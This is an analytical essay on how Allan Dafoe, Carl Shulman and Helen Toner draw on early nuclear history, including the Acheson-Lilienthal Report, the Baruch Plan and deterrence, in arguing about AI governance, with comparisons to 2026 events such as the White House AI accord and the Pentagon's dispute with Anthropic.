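# Nuclear history in the AI governance arguments of Allan Dafoe, Carl Shulman and Helen Toner

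## The three thinkers and the nuclear history they draw on

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and publics can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers often turn to the early history of nuclear weapons. Scientists foresaw the atomic bomb, one state built it first, and officials of that state then seriously discussed handing it to an international body. Allan Dafoe, Carl Shulman and Helen Toner all helped shape the field, and all three have explained their thinking at length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Robert Wiblin hosts the podcast and Keiran Harris produces it. The texts in which the three set out their views run from 2018 to 2025:

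- 18 May 2018: Dafoe's first interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*
- 27 August 2018: version 1.0 of Dafoe's research agenda, Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*
- 17 July 2019: Toner's first interview, Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*
- 27 June 2024: the first part of Shulman's interview, Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, with a second part on government and politics, also from 80,000 Hours
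- 14 February 2025: Dafoe's second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* (2025)
- 5 November 2025: Toner's second interview, which her employer announced in CSET's *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025)

Dafoe studied war before he worked on AI. As a professor at Yale, he researched peace between great powers and reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and he now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His team advises the company on risk management and regulation, as he told 80,000 Hours. He therefore wrote his 2018 texts as an academic and gave the 2025 interview as a senior employee of a leading AI developer.

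80,000 Hours introduces Shulman as a "polymath researcher" whose detailed pictures of a world with superhuman AI have been highly influential. He, Stuart Armstrong and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early model of competition to develop AI.

Toner trained as a chemical engineer in Melbourne and later earned a master's degree in security studies. She advised policymakers and grant-makers on AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, and then helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. She sat on the board of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. She became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET 2025) and is now its executive director, according to her CSET biography.

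Dafoe, Shulman and Toner are connected, so where they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same view from three unconnected people would be. Toner was an affiliate of Dafoe's Oxford centre while she lived in Beijing. In the acknowledgements to his agenda, Dafoe thanks Toner and "especially" a smaller group that includes Shulman, and he cites Shulman's 2013 paper on the dangers of racing. The interviewer, Wiblin, also has a tie to this group. He told listeners in 2019 that CSET's biggest donor also funded 80,000 Hours.

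### From Einstein's letter to the Soviet bomb

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt that uranium might make possible an extremely powerful new kind of bomb and hinting that Germany had seen this too. Britain was the first to start a concerted bomb programme, but because of wartime shortages it merged its effort into the American one, the Manhattan Project, which began in late 1941. The project's scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

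The argument over international control of nuclear weapons started before the first atomic test. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace it to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged both Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations. That September, two of Roosevelt's science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

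Most of Washington expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the technique to exploit poor ore. He backed publishing a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945, believing it would be of little use to Moscow, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The United States responded with the hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union matched it in 1955. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

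### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme would have worked

In January 1946, while the United States still had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, Secretary of State James F. Byrnes set up a committee on atomic controls under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, who chaired the group; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project and the group's dominant scientific voice; and three industry executives. In March, the State Department published the result as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

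The Acheson-Lilienthal Report starts from the finding that, while nations remained rivals, inspection alone could not enforce a promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful ends. The same mines and reactors serve peaceful and military ends, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with them.

Their alternative was to take the rivalry out of the dangerous part of the business, which first required a definition of it. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report an activity is dangerous if it helps to solve, as it stands or after slight alteration, one of the main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning these into weapons. The dangerous list therefore held

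- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

Medical and scientific tracers and small research reactors counted as safe. Power stations were a marginal case. The consultants thought them safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel, adulterated so that it would not readily explode.

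A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have taken over everything on the dangerous list. It would have owned or leased the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, and owned and run the refineries, reactors and separation plants, including those in the United States. It would also have done its own research on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery changed which activities were dangerous. Nations and private firms could have built safe reactors under licence, using fuel leased from the Authority. Because that fuel had to be made in dangerous plants, the consultants estimated that about half of any large atomic power industry would be an international monopoly.

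The Authority's ownership would also give warning of violations. Once only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions. In the words of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not expect a token UN guard to stop it. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that after a seizure the others would still have similar facilities. They estimated that the offender would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to affect a war. Arms controllers now use the term "breakout time" for how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to gain a dangerous capability.

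The handover was to happen in stages, starting with raw materials, then industrial plants and finally explosives, with the United States releasing its secrets in matching stages. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

The scheme had two weaknesses. First, Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing does not work as the consultants hoped, and the consultants conceded that a determined state could remove the denaturant. Without effective denaturing, either the power stations would have had to be classed as dangerous or the warning time would have shrunk. Second, a year's warning protects everyone equally only if nobody starts with bombs, and one party would have had them during a transition of unspecified length.

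### What Baruch changed, and why the talks failed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch also had the power to make policy, and he used it to change the plan. His version, the Baruch Plan, which he presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, removed the great powers' right to veto Security Council action on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also returned much mining and refining to private industry and made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe describe that last change as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where Soviet uranium lay and then withdraw, having given up little.

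Baruch fought hardest over the formal veto, which critics including Acheson thought irrelevant. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, and that the only real sanction was war in any case.

Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own law. This would have required the United States to disarm before any system for verifying compliance had been tested. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

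Historians disagree about how much Baruch was to blame for the failure. One view, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to Shane Maddock, is that Baruch meant the plan as propaganda from the start. Others allow for mixed motives, such as a wish to be more than a messenger for Acheson's committee, or to limit the damage if Moscow cheated. The historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Dafoe's account has shifted somewhat. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that he would "largely blame Stalin and the Soviet Union". In the 2021 paper, he and Zaidi call the failure overdetermined and also give weight to American reluctance, as many in Washington wanted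 the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe.

The second account is more convincing. Stalin would have seen any scheme open enough to reassure the Americans as an intrusion by foreign surveyors, whether it was Lilienthal's version or Baruch's. Baruch's changes probably did not cause the Soviet refusal, though they made it easier to justify. This judgment is tentative because Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written far less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

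### Inspection, nonproliferation and deterrence

The arrangements that states did adopt were more modest. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear material that states and companies continue to own, an arrangement close to the one Lilienthal's consultants had dismissed. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began to sign in 1968, aimed to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The five countries that had them could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties renounced nuclear weapons, accepted IAEA inspection and gained access to civilian technology.

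Peace between the superpowers came to depend on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If one side could destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack, it would be tempted to strike in a crisis, and the weaker side would be tempted to fire first rather than lose its arsenal. Neither side gains by going first if enough weapons are sure to survive, so states put missiles on mobile launchers and on submarines, which are hard to find. Once a state has enough weapons that would survive, more warheads add little, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. Dafoe was already worried in 2018 that AI could help locate the submarines.

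The same logic explains why the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences. A defence that could stop the few missiles left after a first strike would make striking first attractive again. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defended sites, and the two governments later cut the limit to one. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### What a historical analogy can establish

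Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on this history for advice about AI, on subjects ranging from the first years of the atomic age to safety rules for power stations. Critics of the comparison point to important differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy like electricity; it consists largely of software, which is hard to detect; private companies lead its development; and no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger.

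Hatz accepts the differences but argues that they matter less than the critics suppose, because few authors try to copy a nuclear institution exactly. Some borrow vocabulary, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening the computing facilities it would need. Others use the history as a warning, and the Baruch Plan is their usual example against proposals that lock in one country's lead. Still others cite 1946 to show that a drastic idea once had official backing and to argue that it deserves consideration now.

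This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a weaker defence of the advice drawn from it. Hatz kept works that study a nuclear case to make recommendations, and excluded those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with such a case. The review therefore describes how people who find the comparison useful use it, but cannot establish whether their recommendations would work.

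Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they advise readers to study the decisions along the way rather than the outcome. The one failure in 1946 is not enough to estimate how likely an AI agreement is to fail, but it shows that influential people in a state with a monopoly can seriously consider giving it up. It also reveals specific mechanisms, such as the advantage each stage of a handover gives one side.

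A mechanism carries over to a new case only if what drove it is present there too. The Authority's warning system depended on uranium, a traceable mineral with few other uses at the time, so an unauthorised mine was suspicious in itself. Several authors Hatz reviews propose advanced computer chips as the equivalent for AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who develop the idea in detail, concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that a trained model can leak, a danger with no direct nuclear parallel.

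## Allan Dafoe on state control, racing and international agencies

Dafoe's research agenda, published in August 2018, consists mostly of questions. Most of its nuclear passages are in three consecutive sections on why a state might take control of AI research, what could make states race, and what sort of agreement could stop them. He gave some of his answers in the interviews and others in the 2021 paper with Waqar Zaidi.

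### When a state would close AI research

When Dafoe wrote, most basic AI research was public. Researchers published to win recognition, and the work companies kept private mostly applied existing techniques. He thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous, or as strategically important for military or even economic reasons. He asked how likely AI research was to be securitised (treated as a matter of national security) before AI became transformative, which legal tools a state could use to control companies, and how companies and researchers would react.

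He also gives a reason to favour closure. If a race is likely, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. The argument depends on close races being more dangerous, which Dafoe calls plausible but leaves open. He cites an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

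### What could start a race

Dafoe asks which events could set off a race, and suggests a "Sputnik moment" for the public or an "Einstein-Szilard letter" for leaders. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress before the Sputnik satellite went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration, which did not want a space race, tried and failed to persuade the public that the satellite mattered little. Within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and set up the defence research agency now called DARPA. Einstein's letter went privately to President Roosevelt, and the programme that followed was secret. Voters can therefore push a government into a race it does not want, or a government can start one before voters know about it.

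Dafoe thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, was the closest AI had come to a Sputnik moment by 2018, though mainly in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where people hold the game in high regard.

A race may start without a triggering event. In his first interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said that if one government believes another sees AI as strategic, it has to prepare for how that rival might behave, even if it doubts that AI is strategic. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which the media and serious national security thinkers seized on. Putin seems to have made the remark off the cuff while commenting on students' science projects, and he went on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world. Dafoe concluded that talk of an arms race can help cause one. The same caution applies to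 nuclear comparisons, because anyone who likens AI to the bomb is also telling governments that AI is strategic.

### How the nuclear comparison fails

The agenda lists several precedents for an AI race, including the nuclear arms race, patent races, industrialisation and electrification. Dafoe asks how each one fails as an analogy, and leaves the question for other researchers.

Dafoe had already given part of an answer that May, speaking to Wiblin and Harris. He began with an economic difference. Nuclear energy was useful but not "crucially useful", whereas AI looked likely to transform every sector of the economy, so the incentives to develop it are much stronger. He then said that dangerous capabilities are difficult to separate from beneficial ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could list activities that a country had little reason to undertake unless it was thinking about a bomb. With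 AI, a powerful agent built for one task can often do another that is dangerous.

The two differences make each other worse. In 1946 a government could have given up the dangerous atomic activities and lost little current income. Giving up capable AI would reduce growth across a country's economy, and its government could not limit the loss by giving up only the dangerous part.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI accidents are probably harder to imagine in advance than nuclear accidents, and harder to prevent because AI, unlike bombs and power plants, is a complex adaptive system. They also list differences that favour international control of AI: the great powers of 2021 had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and knew more about each other.

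### Four models of an international agency

Dafoe expects cooperation to begin with informal norms, move on to weak treaties and end with institutions. He sketches four models of an outside body that could help to prevent an AI arms race, in order of increasing power:

- A safety agency sets common standards. Dafoe calls this "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", and crucial because the parties need common knowledge of what counts as compliance.
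- A verifier, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, also checks compliance and rules on breaches. It then authorises states to impose sanctions.
- An enforcer has enough power of its own to make states comply.
- An "Atomic Development Authority" controls the dangerous materials itself. For AI this would mean a global development programme, sufficiently outside the great powers' control, with a monopoly on the strategic technology.

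With a verifier, the great powers keep the means of punishment. An enforcer or an Authority would require them to give up real power to a body that might later abuse it, so Dafoe asks what is known about building a government that will not become totalitarian. He also mentions routes that need no agency, such as a winning coalition or "stabilization" of the world by one or a few of the racers.

The Authority model requires a clear line between dangerous and safe activities, which Dafoe had said AI lacks. The agenda also does not specify whether an AI authority would hold computer chips, trained models, research staff or all of them, whereas the consultants of 1946 could specify uranium. A standards agency or a verifier needs a line too, but can work with a rough one and revise it, so these weaker models are more plausible for AI.

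Dafoe did not think the failure of the Baruch Plan counted against the Authority model, because he largely blamed Stalin for the outcome. He told Wiblin and Harris that the episode "wasn't a clean, natural experiment" on whether binding international control can work. If one party would have refused any scheme, its refusal is little evidence about the merits of this one. That is a fair point about the Authority's design, but it is less reassuring about the prospects of a future authority, which would also need the consent of governments that distrust foreign inspectors.

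### Six conditions for cooperation, in 1946 and in 2026

Dafoe conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI under six conditions. In 2018 he judged that AI did worse than other domains on four of them and could do better on two. He did not apply the list to particular cases, so the last two columns of the table are this report's application of it, with reasons given below.

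| Condition | Dafoe on AI, 2018 | Atomic energy, 1946 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties see a strong shared interest in agreement | Possibly better | Weak | Strong among developers, weaker in government |
| They otherwise trust each other | Possibly better | Fading | Weak |
| They agree on what compliance means | Worse | Partly | No |
| Compliance is easy to verify, quickly and publicly | Worse | No | No |
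| A party loses little if another defects | Worse | No | No |
| Incentives to defect are otherwise low | Worse | No | No |

In 1946 neither the American nor the Soviet government feared an arms race enough to give up much to avoid one. From November 1945 General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or a race, and expected to catch up or compensate in other ways. In 2026 the people building AI are voicing the most alarm. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later plan for legislation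 "regulatory capture". Companies cannot sign treaties, so their alarm satisfies the condition that was missing in 1946 only if governments come to share it.

Trust was already declining in 1946 because of disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring that February. Dafoe was hopeful about AI because he saw the relationship between China and the West as relatively cooperative. That hope now looks less justified. The Next Web (September 2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported that three American security agencies had accused the firms of "industrial-scale" copying of American models.

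Atomic energy planners did best at defining compliance, because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report at least listed dangerous activities in detail, even if its reliance on denatured fuel was a mistake. Governments have no such list for AI. Verification is still a problem. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Governments would probably want to hide at least as much from a rival state.

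The risk from defection depends largely on breakout time. The 1946 consultants hoped for a year or more of warning, but the United States would have kept its bombs during the transition, and both governments wanted the weapon for its military value. For AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress is that fast, a few months of secret work gives a larger advantage, which shortens the warning and makes cheating more tempting.

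On this reading, AI in 2026 meets Dafoe's conditions for an agreement no better than atomic energy did when the talks failed, and it does worse on the definition of compliance. The conditions cannot support a forecast, because Dafoe offers them as conjectures, does not weight them, and thought that new technical methods might improve both verification and breakout time.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from the early atomic years

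Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the period and discuss preventive attack as a tenth. The most hopeful lesson is that a very disruptive technology, arriving in a time of crisis, can make radical proposals respectable. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed some obligations that were more binding and intrusive than those of the UN Charter, and no other weapon of the 1940s prompted such a proposal.

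The support was broad, but much of it did not last. In December 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted concessions, such as a more liberal Soviet regime, in return for atomic information. By September 1945, just before he retired, he had dropped that demand and proposed a covenant with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking to officials near the end of their careers for idealistic policies, since such officials risk little. Hard-headed defenders of the national interest, such as Baruch, made international control more credible but then quickly abandoned it. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer was calling for the United States to withdraw from the talks.

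The most striking evidence concerns secrecy. Groves was confident of a long monopoly partly because he was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and since he could not reveal this, others could not test his reasoning. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb much sooner than Groves did, but secrecy rules stifled them. Secrecy also hampered the armed forces. In January 1946, planners named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe note that secrecy can also shield a conciliatory step from a hawkish public, as in Richard Nixon's opening to China. Still, the record weakens the 2018 argument for closing AI research, because secrecy that may protect a lead can also stop a government from finding out how short that lead is.

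Public opinion pushed both for and against international control. Domestic pressure committed President Truman to the principle before his Secretary of State had tried to get anything in return, and the spy scare of February 1946 then turned the public towards military control. People also held views that were hard to reconcile. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent did not want to share the secret of the bomb, but 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long.

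Scientists had knowledge that policymakers lacked. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues how atomic energy worked and drafted most of their plan. The scientists' movement became a powerful lobby, with more influence than its numbers would suggest. But its members were outside Truman's inner circle and often could only react to events, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. They also spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among many signs that policy came from muddling through, with unclear responsibilities and large egos, more than from strategy.

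They think a better process probably would not have saved the plan. Inspections open enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where the Soviet plants were, making them easier to attack. Negotiating was also risky for the United States, which could lose diplomatic leverage or reveal how few bombs it had. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity or a Soviet Union content with junior status. The conflict between openness and security is the lesson that applies most directly to AI, because it can arise between any two governments that fear each other, regardless of the technology or the leaders involved.

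During the monopoly years, generals and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for preventive war. The United States had neither the means nor the public support for one. It held 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, it knew little about where to aim them, and its population was tired of war. Officials who expected a long monopoly also saw no urgency. Groves's overestimate of how long the monopoly would last thus weakened the case for an attack as well as the case for an agreement. Better intelligence about a rival's progress in AI could strengthen both cases.

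### Military competition and restraint

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe discusses the risk of nuclear war but does not return to the Baruch Plan. He says that American and Soviet brinkmanship arguably did more expected harm to humanity than the world wars did, where expected harm is the harm of a nuclear war multiplied by its probability. His example of a "structural risk" is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which legitimate leaders gambled because of the rivalry they were in, without any faulty weapons or criminal misuse. Testing a single weapon would not have revealed that danger, and he thinks testing a single AI model would not reveal such risks either, so governments have to deal with them.

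His view of restraint comes from his earlier academic work on whether societies control their technology. A new technology opens a door, he told 80,000 Hours, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He relies on the case of Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan lived without firearms for roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within decades the Japanese had modernised. Japan had been able to keep guns out only as long as stronger outsiders left it alone. Wiblin added that it had much of that time because it was surrounded by sea.

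For AI, this implies that a country that holds back alone can do so only for a time. That fits Dafoe's claim in the same interview that global coordination is almost necessary and sufficient for a good outcome. Nuclear history shows that rivals can hold back together, as the two superpowers did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Japan's restraint was one-sided, so its collapse is weak evidence about mutual restraint.

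Dafoe also described a pressure with no close nuclear parallel. The cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold every two years, which puts such models within reach of many more actors. His "win condition" was that responsible developers control the best models and use them to defend against misuse of older ones. This would require the leading developers, one of which employs Dafoe, to be trustworthy, but it would not require an Atomic Development Authority.

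### Securitisation in 2026

In the Manhattan Project, the American government paid for the research, put a general in charge and decided who could know what. Under ordinary regulation, private firms do the work and the government sets rules for it. The government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 include elements of both.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, comes closest to regulation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. The commitments are voluntary,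 so they are lighter than most regulation. They resemble a national version of Dafoe's standards agency.

The Pentagon has used more force against Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (October 2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, notes that the majority accepted that the company's influence over its own models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation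 under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. The Pentagon's action is securitisation by Dafoe's definition, since officials turned a dispute over terms of use into a matter of national security. It hardly resembles the Manhattan Project, in which the government brought in experts and did not label them a risk for setting conditions.

The closest parallel to wartime secrecy is in code-breaking. According to Digg (December 2026) in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The small team resembles the way Groves ran the Manhattan Project. But this was a request to private companies about one field of research, and the companies had told the government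 about the weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings. A binding order, with officials choosing who may do the work, would be much closer to the Manhattan Project.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). Bush and Conant gave Stimson a similar warning about the bomb in 1944, and their forecast proved far more accurate than Groves's.

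## Carl Shulman on strategic advantage and trust between rivals

Carl Shulman thinks AI could give one state a strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to change what it can force on others. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, but Shulman is concerned with an AI lead that a rival might never close. He wants governments to strike deals before anyone knows which state will have the advantage.

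Shulman makes little use of nuclear history. In the two 2024 interviews he does not mention the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan or the years of American nuclear monopoly. He compares AI with nuclear power and nuclear weapons to explain why states will want it, makes one remark about enforcing a ban on nuclear weapons, and warns several times that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), he discusses nuclear war as one of several disasters that governments could make less likely at a reasonable cost. His historical examples include the Soviet biological weapons programme and the American effort to track asteroids.

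### From research to weapons

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already written about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that can do almost any human job, including AI research, designs its own successors and speeds up technological progress. In 2024 Shulman described the economics to Wiblin and Harris. A human brain runs on 20 watts of power, which costs less than a cent an hour. An Nvidia H100 chip, which he thought came close to the brain in computing power but not in memory, cost about $30,000. If software running on that chip could replace a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn back the chip's price in 300 hours.

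The next step is from research to industry. Today an extra factory is worth little without people to staff it. Capable robots would remove that limit, and factories, robots and power plants could multiply together. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks a robot with good enough control software could replace several workers and pay for itself in well under a year. The best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them within a year. He expects better technology to cut the doubling time for energy to about a month, whereas the world economy now takes about 15 years to double.

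The energy limit on this growth is high. People use roughly 10<sup>13</sup> watts, and about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would give each person a million watts, enough to run 50,000 AI workers as energy-efficient as a human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots.

Shulman cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent. He roughly estimates that the American-led coalition inflicted hundreds or even a thousand casualties for each one it suffered, largely because it had guided munitions and its technology was a few decades ahead. An automated economy would also allow a state to build far more weapons. He imagines trillions of tiny drones that need no human operators, and thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Other small machines would slip behind a rival's lines to find and sabotage its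 nuclear weapons. A state one or two years behind might then lose its deterrent without either side suffering many casualties.

The size of the gap depends on compounding. If industry doubles every *d* months, a state with a lead of *L* months has 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times its rival's output when the rival starts to grow. Shulman takes monthly doubling and a one-year lead, which gives 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. With the same lead, doubling every three months would give 16, and doubling once a year would give only 2.

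A gap like that would normally shrink once the leader ran short of energy and materials while the follower kept growing. Ten doublings of today's energy use would already reach 5 per cent of the sunlight. But the leader could use its head start to occupy what nobody owns, including most of the ocean, the Moon and the asteroids. A lead of one year could then become permanent, even after every state had the same AI. AI competition would then have a finish line, which Helen Toner doubts. Whether the lead becomes permanent is more a political question than a technical one, because states could agree in advance how to divide those resources, as Shulman wants them to.

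According to Shulman, the vast majority of economists reject the forecast and give an extremely low probability to growth speeding up even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Their main argument is the Baumol effect, in which the activities AI cannot speed up come to dominate the economy and hold it back, much as services came to outweigh agriculture. Shulman replies that AI able to learn every human job would leave few such bottlenecks. He concedes that a process that takes a fixed number of days, such as growing a crystal, could be a limit, but he has not found one that would stop the growth.

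In 2024 Shulman thought the transition was more likely than not to begin within 20 years. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before supports the first step of his argument, in which AI speeds up AI research, but it is not evidence that factories can double every month.

### A monopoly that did not bring domination

Shulman thinks nuclear power, a common example of states turning down a useful technology, is the wrong precedent for AI. Reactors offered somewhat cheaper and cleaner electricity, but a country that built many of them, as France did, could not supply the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War because it had too few. By contrast, every major power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them. Shulman expects AI to have some of the strategic appeal of nuclear weapons and far more economic value than reactors. A country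 could restrict nuclear power on its own, but holding back AI would require all the great powers to agree.

The comparison explains why states wanted the bomb, but not what the first nuclear state could do with it. The United States did not use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs, few known targets and little public support for a preventive war. Its leaders also did not want to look like the aggressor, as Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

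Several of those restraints would be weaker in Shulman's scenario. Automated factories would end the shortage of weapons, and swarms of small machines could find the targets. Wiblin suggested that a state would be more willing to disarm an enemy if it could do so without killing anyone. Shulman answered that the state might have even fewer qualms about outgrowing its rival. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was a lead in only one scarce weapon, so it is weak evidence of how a state would act if it led in almost everything.

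It does count against the idea that superiority alone produces obedience. Winter-Levy adds that the United States was technologically far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Moscow because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation over the issues it cares about most. Shulman's argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI can remove that threat.

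### Could AI undo second-strike capability?

Dafoe warned in 2018 that better sensing could expose missile submarines and mobile launchers. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former director for technology at the White House National Security Council, told Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI would probably not end deterrence. They agree with Shulman about the stakes. They think even a state far ahead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a rival that can answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. To take away that ability, an attacker would have to destroy the whole arsenal at once, cut the links between leaders and their weapons, or shoot down any surviving missiles.

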